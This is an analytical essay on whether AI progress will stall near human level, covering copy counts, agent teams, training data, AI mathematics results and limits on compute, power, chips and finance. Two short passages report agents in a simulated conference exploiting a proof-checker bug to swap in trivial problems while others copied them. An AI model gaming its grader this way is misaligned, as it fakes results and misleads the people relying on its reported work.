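Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count the intelligence of AI collectives and organisations. This qualification matters because most of the six advantages let a machine do more of what it can already do, and they do not show that a single AI would have ideas beyond any person's reach. The researchers accept that individual systems might stall near human level. If they did, the case against a plateau would depend on how many could run, how fast they were, and how well they worked together.

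### How many copies, and how fast?

Suppose that a human-level system working at a person's pace needs a fixed amount of effective compute, and that its developer can afford to run exactly one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after t years

number of copies × speed of each copy = 10^t

After one year, the developer could run ten copies at a person's pace or one copy ten times as fast. After three years, it could run 1,000 copies at a person's pace, one copy 1,000 times as fast, or a combination such as 100 copies at ten times the pace. After five years, it could run 100,000 copies at a person's pace, or 1,000 copies at a hundred times that pace, each doing a year's thinking in less than four days.

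The results depend heavily on the growth rate. The table shows how many copies could run at a person's pace under four estimates.

| Growth each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold: cheaper hardware and better software only | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 4.6-fold: Epoch AI's figure for agent capacity in the year to November 2026 | 4–5 | 97 | 2,060 |
| 10-fold: the estimate above | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
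| 25-fold: the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 25 | 15,625 | 9.8 million |

Even at the slowest rate, one AI worker would become a thousand copies within five years. But the calculation assumes that only efficiency gains change how much compute each copy needs. If developers keep switching to larger models, each copy will need more compute, so there will be fewer copies than calculated. Developers will also want some of the compute for training and experiments.

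It is easier to use extra computing power to run more copies of an AI than to make each copy faster. A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can handle extra conversations, but they can speed up a single conversation only so far, because they have to keep passing data to one another. Most of the growth in computing power would therefore probably go into running more copies.

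### Hardware overhang

A developer might start with far more than one copy. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for some kind of AI but nobody has written the software. Suppose the world's computers have just enough power to run one human-level system today, but the software arrives five years late. Cheaper hardware and higher spending together increase the stock of hardware about 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5), so there would be enough for about 740 copies by then. A delay in software would therefore make the eventual change more abrupt.

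Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, so by that estimate an overhang began to build up then. But Blue Gene/L was far too slow to train today's models, which weakens the older argument for an overhang. A newer argument is that training takes so much computing power that the machines used for it can run many copies of the model once training ends.

If Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP took 100 days, the machines averaged about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If a human-level system needed 10^17 operations a second, Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, the same machines could run about 580 copies of it. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14, they could run about 580,000.

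However, estimates of the brain's computation may be a poor guide to how much compute an AI needs. Some models do well on hard problems only by reasoning at great length, which uses a lot of compute for every answer. If the first human-level system works like that, the overhang will be much smaller. The Navier–Stokes effort gives a rough idea of current costs. OpenAI told reporters that it spent "millions of dollars" and used roughly 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means a few million, each agent cost a few hundred dollars for at most a week's work. At that price, a large company could already afford thousands of agents for an important problem, though not for everything it does.

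### Can many human-level minds do superhuman work?

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence requires better results than tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work in that time, and the 100,000 copies in the tenfold example could put in as many in two years. But those copies would have the ability of a typical person, and 200,000 years of typical work may not achieve as much as 200,000 years of expert work. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

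Some work also cannot be split up. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest must be done in order, then the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law, which engineers use for parallel computers, limits how much extra copies of an AI can speed up a job. If 90% of the job can be split among copies, 1,000 copies finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can make it ten times as fast. If 99% can be split, 1,000 copies finish 91 times as fast. Faster copies also speed up the part that must be done in order, so an increase in speed helps more than the same increase in the number of copies.

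Coordinating more agents also takes more work. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. An AI organisation could have less need for layers of management than a human one because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from having members who know and notice different things, and it is unclear how much copies of one model can gain from working together.

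Copies can also spread a bad idea quickly. The report describes an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and many others soon did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

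*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of agent teams. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same total compute for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Mistakes multiplied most when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results.

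Amdahl's law predicts little or no gain on work that has to be done in order, but not a loss. The loss arose because the team members had to share a fixed amount of compute and spent some of it on messages. That is a fair way to compare team structures but a harsh test of the argument from copying, in which new copies bring extra compute with them. Results look better when teams get more compute. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Claude models beat a single one by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The team used 3.75 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so some of the gain came from extra compute rather than teamwork.

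Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave teams of 1 to 32 agents the same job of building web applications and counted the tokens they used. Total token use rose throughout as teams grew. It rose more slowly than the number of agents up to about eight agents, and faster beyond that. The experiment used a single model, and these figures don't measure the quality of the work.

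Better organisation can greatly reduce these coordination problems. The software company Cursor asked teams of agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares Cursor's old and new ways of organising the agents, using the same models. With the model Grok 4.5, the old team had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits before Cursor paused it, less than two hours in. The new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours and passed 80% of a test it had never seen. Some of the new team's agents only planned and others only carried out the plans, agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicting edits. Cursor was testing its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the limit of eight or so agents comes from a particular way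 of organising them.

Much larger teams have since succeeded in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check line by line. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had needed 11 days. The larger team was about nine times as fast, but it had at least ten times as many agents, a newer model, and 47 results that the earlier team had already proved. It used only a third as many output tokens, so it did not waste more effort overall.

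Proofs of this kind suit a team unusually well. Mathematicians had known for decades how to prove the theorem, the agents could work on separate parts, and software could reject any faulty step. The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence that a team can go beyond what people have done, since nobody had solved that problem before. But OpenAI used a model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and the reports do not say how far one copy would have got alone. If a single copy could have found the proof given enough time, the other 9,999 mainly saved time. To find out whether a team can be cleverer than its members, researchers would have to give one agent as much compute as the whole team and let it work as long as it needed.

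## Could reliance on human data and judgment hold AI near human level?

The most plausible reason for AI to stop near human level is that it learns from people. Developers train language models on human writing, use human ratings to improve the models' answers, and rely on human researchers to decide what to change next. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, argues that AI will level off at about the current level of human knowledge because books and the internet already hold most of what people have learned, and new knowledge depends on slow experiments. It predicts that AI will at most resemble a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

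No living person comes close to that limit, so even under this pessimistic view, AI could surpass every individual expert in breadth. A stricter view is that AI can at most equal the people whose work it learned from.

### Imitation

A language model first learns to predict text. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually did. A perfect predictor would continue a text as its author would, mistakes included. If all the text came from average chess players, the model would play average chess. More compute would bring it closer to human performance, with shrinking gains as it approached that level.

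However, predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the primes from the number has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, a chemist can report a surprising result, but a model that predicted it would need to understand the reaction better than the chemist did.

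A model trained to predict human text still has room to improve at prediction after it reaches human level. But it may not learn to make the harder predictions, because they are rare and make little difference to the average error. And a model that knows more than an author may still write like the author, because that is what it learned to do.

Models can also outperform the people they learn from by averaging out mistakes. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated 1000 or below. When the model always chose the move it rated most probable, it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than the one a given player would choose. The method did not work for a model trained on players rated up to 1500, probably because their games varied less. Averaging does not take a model far beyond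 the people it learned from.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning removes the human-level ceiling more thoroughly. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have solved the problem before. For example, Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects mathematical problems that have no known solution but whose answers a program can check.

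The model does have to succeed occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, it falls to 0.1%. Human text therefore remains useful because it gives a model enough skill for some of its attempts to succeed.

In some cases even that is unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), started with only the rules. It improved by repeating a loop:

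1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search looks several moves ahead, guided by those suggestions, and finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays against itself using the moves from the search.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest those moves directly and to predict the winners of the games. The next search then starts from a better network.

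AlphaZero's chess rating in 2017 was just below 3500, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The highest human rating ever is 2882. A gap of about 600 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 97%.

DeepMind built a Go program that learned without human games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. The imitator predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

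The essay on exponential takeoff gives these successes little weight, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly but cannot simulate the world. A simulator for self-driving cars contains only the situations its programmers thought of. This objection is fair for robots and most of science, but weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof itself.

### Passing through the human range

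If human skill were a natural stopping point, AI progress should have slowed at that level in the fields where AI reached it first. AI Impacts, a research group, measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. These included chess, Go, draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and a strategy video game (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). The last row of the table, from AI Impacts (2020), covers labelling photographs.

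| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any person, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than any person, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any person, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

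Times from average to best human level are harder to find, partly because some programs only faced experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes. A rough figure exists for chess, where an average player is rated about 1500. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a small-computer program rated 1631 in 1984 and finds that programs passed the best humans by 2005, 21 years later. The full rise from average to best took longer, because Belle, a machine built only for chess, had already reached master level in 1983.

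None of these programs stalled at the top of the human range. According to AI Impacts, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating is poorly documented, but there is no sign of a slowdown at the level of the best players. Progress in draughts ended in 2007, but only because programmers solved the game and nobody can improve on perfect play.

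The slow crossings also show how easy it is to mistake ordinary progress for a plateau. Chess programs spent decades between beginner and champion level, although no barrier kept them there.

### Running out of human text

Unlike game-playing programs, which can work from a relatively small set of rules, language models need a very large number of examples, and the supply of human text is limited. Genewein and colleagues call the point where it runs out the "data wall". Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text, adjusted for quality and for how often developers can reuse it, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032.

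Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the best amount of training data grows roughly with the square root of compute, so eight times as much text would be the best amount for about 70 times as much compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. At that rate, developers would reach 70 times Qwen3's compute in about three years, or around 2028.

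The obvious substitute for human text is text that models write themselves. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can lead to what researchers call "model collapse". They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Every model produced rare facts and phrasings a little less often than they appeared in its training data, so these gradually disappeared. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

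Collapse depends on throwing away the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace old data. If the data accumulate instead, the error stays below its initial value multiplied by

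1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

To improve a model rather than just avoid collapse, the new text has to be better than what the model would normally write. Developers can let a model reason at length or make many attempts, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them directly. This is close to what AlphaZero does. Simulations and conversations with users provide more data. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to overtake general text prediction as the largest use of training compute. Developers probably would not devote so much compute to these stages if they did not work.

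Better algorithms could also reduce the need for text. Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years, at seven hours a book, would get through about 2.5 billion words. Qwen3 was trained on about ten thousand times as much text. In the comments on the takeoff essay, one reader argued that better algorithms must exist because people learn from so little. The author replied that people do not start from nothing, since evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. Even so, the brain shows that a system with the right starting point can learn a great deal from little text.

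Genewein and colleagues expect that the data wall will at worst slow progress, though they do not rule out a serious slowdown. That seems right for skills that a model can practise and a computer can check. But generating more text will not supply facts about the world that nobody has recorded.

### Human concepts

AI could have plenty of data and still be confined to human ideas, a possibility Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Their coauthor Alexander Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover truly new basic concepts, because something that experiences the world has to connect symbols to physical reality. On this view, today's models inherit concepts such as force and causality from human writing and can recombine them very quickly, but cannot add to them.

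The report supports this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only what people knew before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

But no person of that time could have done it either. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, building on one another's concepts and on new measurements. A fairer test would let the AI carry out experiments and train its successors on the results. The thought experiment does show that thinking cannot replace observation. If AI has to test new concepts against nature, it can advance only as fast as the experiments, which may take months or years. That could greatly slow progress in science, but it would not explain why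 AI would stop near human level.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of the abstraction barrier, because new concepts there need no experiments. At the start of 2026, AI was still mainly a research assistant in the field. Scientific American reported that since October, AI had helped settle about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It mostly helped by finding relevant work in the literature, but at least two of the proofs were original and needed little human input. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

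On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it, none of which anyone had solved before.

The results took about three hours of computing each, on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. A team of 10,000 agents, like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would have cost far more. This is evidence against the idea that each AI system will stall near human level and only huge teams will go further.

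djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Some of the year's solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

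AI also did more than search for counterexamples, which might have required more persistence than insight. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The October papers give some indication of how new the ideas were. One proved that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never managed to rule out zeros in a whole strip like this, yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper settled whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the AI's proof works without one.

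Mathematicians recognised their own work in some of the AI solutions. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, said of the unit distance result that AI was helping people explore the cathedral of mathematics they had built over centuries, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Human researchers have also used AI's ideas, adapting the main technique from that result within a week to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder.

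Much of this looks like very skilful recombination, as we would expect from Lerchner's argument. But recombination was enough to solve problems that no living mathematician had been able to solve. Even if AI is confined to human concepts, far more can be done with those concepts than people have done so far. In mathematics, at least, the abstraction barrier cannot produce a plateau near human level.

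### Human graders

A computer program can check a formal proof, however clever the proof is. Nobody has a comparable program for judging a business plan or a legal strategy, so developers rely more on human ratings. Training on those ratings improves a model while it is worse than its raters. Once the model surpasses them, they may no longer be able to tell a better plan from one that only sounds better, and further training may make the model more persuasive without making it more capable.

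Human grading is also slow. If an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, 10,000 answers would take that expert about five working years. AI developers need feedback that is quick and detailed, covers general ability, and still works when the AI is better than people. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of getting such feedback the "evaluation problem".

Judging work is often easier than doing it, so training on human ratings can make a model somewhat better than its raters. AI can help it improve further by pointing out flaws that the raters would miss. Genewein and colleagues also suggest having AI systems compete, or giving them open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Competition works well if the contest has a clear winner. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but a developer may wait a long time to find out whether an AI has made any.

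Automatic graders have their own weaknesses. The agents that exploited a bug in a proof checker scored well without solving the problem, and more capable systems will find more of these flaws. The solution is to improve the grader, but someone has to notice the flaw first.

Some evidence suggests that progress is faster where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with earlier ones. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast on three of four measures, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a computer marks its answers too. It allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have been training on. Easy checking may therefore help only when developers use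 it for training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

Results in other fields are weaker. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still listed legal reasoning among the great challenges for AI, and found that robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. That month, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI failed at over 95% of remote freelance projects. Models have since improved, but even the best recent ones fell short of the standard for employees in Epoch AI's tests of office work.

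These scores are low, but that doesn't mean they have plateaued. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents' scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Difficulty checking AI's work also doesn't explain every weakness. It is easy to see whether a robot has washed a dish, but training the robot is hard because practising with real dishes takes time and simulated ones behave differently.

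AI's results in games and mathematics refute the general claim that a system built by people, or trained on their work, cannot exceed them. They are much weaker evidence of how soon AI will exceed people in other fields. A test of a computer program may take minutes, a chemistry experiment days and a clinical trial years, and people may never agree on whether a law was a good idea. AI will probably pass human ability later where feedback is slower, unless skills from mathematics and programming carry over. So far they have carried over only partly, as the office tests show.

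### Human researchers

A different argument is that AI progress could slow near human level because of the limits of the people who build it. Researchers can easily see what is wrong with a system less capable than they are. As it approaches their own level, they may find it harder to spot its mistakes or think of better training tasks. On this argument, the level at which progress slows depends on the researchers' own ability, and would be higher if they were much cleverer.

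But researchers do not need to outthink a system to improve it. The people who built AlphaZero could not have beaten it at Go, but they could improve it because they could measure how often each version won. The argument is stronger where researchers have no such measure, because there they again face the evaluation problem.

AI that matched its developers could also help with their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the total research effort of AI would keep growing by many orders of magnitude after AI matched the best human researchers. But more effort might not help much with deciding which questions are worth asking. This judgment is hard to check, and models did badly at it when METR had them design evaluations. Until AI gets better at it, human researchers could remain a bottleneck even while AI does most of the programming and runs most of the experiments.

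## How fast is AI computing power growing, and what could stop it?

Developers may find ways around the limits of human text and human graders, but they still need more compute every year, and someone has to build it and pay for it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train the largest language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The compute in one training run is

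number of chips × useful speed of each chip × length of the run

and developers have raised all three. The cost of the largest runs has gone up 3.5-fold a year, while the calculation that a dollar buys has gone up 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2, which matches the fivefold trend to within rounding. Longer runs explain part of the extra cost. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, so spending on the machines in use at any one time must have grown about 2.5-fold:

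1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (more spending on chips) × 1.49 (better chips for the money) ≈ 5.2

The supply of AI hardware is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

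Over four years these rates lead to very different places.

| Quantity | Growth each year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 625-fold |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold | 150-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |

The bottom row is roughly the growth that better chips alone would give if spending stayed constant. At that rate, a 625-fold increase would take about 16 years instead of four. The fivefold figure in the top row is also quite uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from fourfold to sixfold, which compounds to between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold over four years.

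The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales only by using a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the AI hardware in use worldwide was equivalent to about 16 million H100s (the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). If each H100 did 10^15 operations a second and developers got 40% of that in practice, this hardware could do about 2 × 10^29 operations in a year. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, would have used 1/400 of that. If training runs grow 625-fold while the chip supply grows 39-fold, the share rises 16-fold, to about 4%. So the world as a whole won't run short of chips for training for some years, although a single developer could.

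Forecasters have predicted the end of this growth before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2022 that the previous decade's growth could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. It cited the cost of training, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of managing traffic between thousands of processors. By CSET's figures, compute had grown 600,000-fold between a well-known model of 2012 and one of 2020, or 5.3-fold a year. It has grown almost as fast since. The problems were real, but developers could still solve them by spending more, because the sums were small compared with the world economy, which is much less true now.

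A more optimistic forecast, published by Epoch AI in 2024, has been more accurate so far. Epoch AI studied four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall". The latency wall exists because each training step has to finish before the next one starts, so beyond some point extra chips cannot make a run any faster. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and if growth continues at fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size in about 2029.

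### Electric power

AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Chips do about 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year, so if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electrical power it needs grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 / 1.4). The next table applies that growth rate from 30 GW. It assigns 72% of the added capacity to the United States because that share of AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, according to customs data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

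| Year | World total at year's end (GW) | Added in the year | Added in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 | 24 | 17 |
| 2027 | 96 | 42 | 30 |
| 2028 | 171 | 75 | 54 |
| 2029 | 305 | 134 | 97 |

In an interview summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks that the US can add 20 GW a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and better use of the grid, and that power will not be a problem. On these figures, that would be enough for 2026 but not for 2027. OpenAI has asked the US government to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, which would be enough until about 2029. OpenAI put 2024 additions at 51 GW in the US and 429 GW in China.

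Power is a softer limit than it seems, because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. A data centre that draws 1 GW uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.5 billion at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre itself can cost $50 billion, or $10 billion a year over five years. If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost would rise by only about 10%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users, or build their own generators when the grid connection is slow. People nearby then face higher electricity bills, which is one way a power shortage becomes a political problem.

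A single training run could also outgrow any one site. Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW if trends up to 2025 continued. But a developer can split a run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how each site could train a copy of the model on part of the data and then combine its updates with the others', as copies of a model already do. Epoch sketched a 10 GW run spread across about a dozen sites. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because one big site is simpler.

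### Chips and memory

TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips. In 2024 it made the equivalent of one to two million H100s. So far, AI companies have got more chips partly by taking over production lines that would otherwise have made chips for phones and computers, which can happen only once. One reader discussing *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the future of compute, estimated that AI was using 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and that AI chip production was growing 1.65-fold a year. At that pace, AI would fill all existing capacity between late 2029 and 2031. Another reader expected trouble by about 2028. Once existing capacity is full, growth would depend on new factories, which take four to five years to plan and build.

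Patel expects memory to be a tighter limit than either processors or power. An AI chip has to fetch the model's numbers repeatedly, so it needs stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. The cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that hardware in general is scarce. Microsoft has cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But the shortage has not stopped the growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

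Scarce chips have already changed what developers build. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI used less compute for the main text-prediction stage of GPT-5, in 2025, than for the model before it. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. Another such jump would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which it also needed to serve users and run experiments. Improving the models by training them to reason took much less compute. Many people took the smaller run as a sign that scaling was over, but Josh You of Epoch AI thought it was a pause while new data centres went up. He did not expect a text-prediction run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

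### Construction times

Bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait between deciding to invest and using the result.

| Investment | What has to happen | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
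| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time investors must wait to see whether their investment paid off. This slows growth because investors want to see that result before they put ten times as much into the next round. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. Allowing for the longer waits moved the date to about 2035.

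Events since then have mostly gone against this forecast. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Meta's Hyperion site, which the analysis did not expect until late 2029 or 2030, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Investors also have not waited for results. By the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

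But waiting times do seem to be affecting the largest sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Hyperion will fall well short of that, so the trend will slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

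### The longest useful training run

A developer can also get more compute by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a run that starts later uses better ones. If a developer's run is too long, a competitor can start later, finish at the same time, and have a better model.

Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the figures that Epoch AI used, so each year's delay makes a run 4.05 times as productive per day. A run that starts L years before the date then achieves an amount proportional to

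L × 4.05^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). A two-year run would achieve less than half as much. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49-fold a year, the best length falls to eight months.

If the trend at the time of the analysis continued, the largest runs would reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs would then stop getting longer, and growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster to compensate. Over four years, computing power would increase 163-fold instead of 625-fold. The calculation assumes that developers cannot improve the algorithm during a run. To the extent that they can, longer runs make sense.

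This limit is unusual because it comes from improvements in algorithms and chips. If those improvements stopped, there would be no reason to cut a training run short.

### Money

The big technology companies have paid for most of the hardware so far, and their capital spending is catching up with the cash their businesses generate. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake this cash in the third quarter of 2026, and it more or less did. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning that they invested more than their operations brought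 in. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

These companies are still profitable, and Meta alone has $82 billion in cash and securities, so none is close to running out of money. But they now need outside investors to keep the growth going (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported its results, although its revenue had beaten forecasts.

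AI developers depend even more on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue was then less than $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion to five data centre projects. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part Broadcom didn't back pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support to the data centres.

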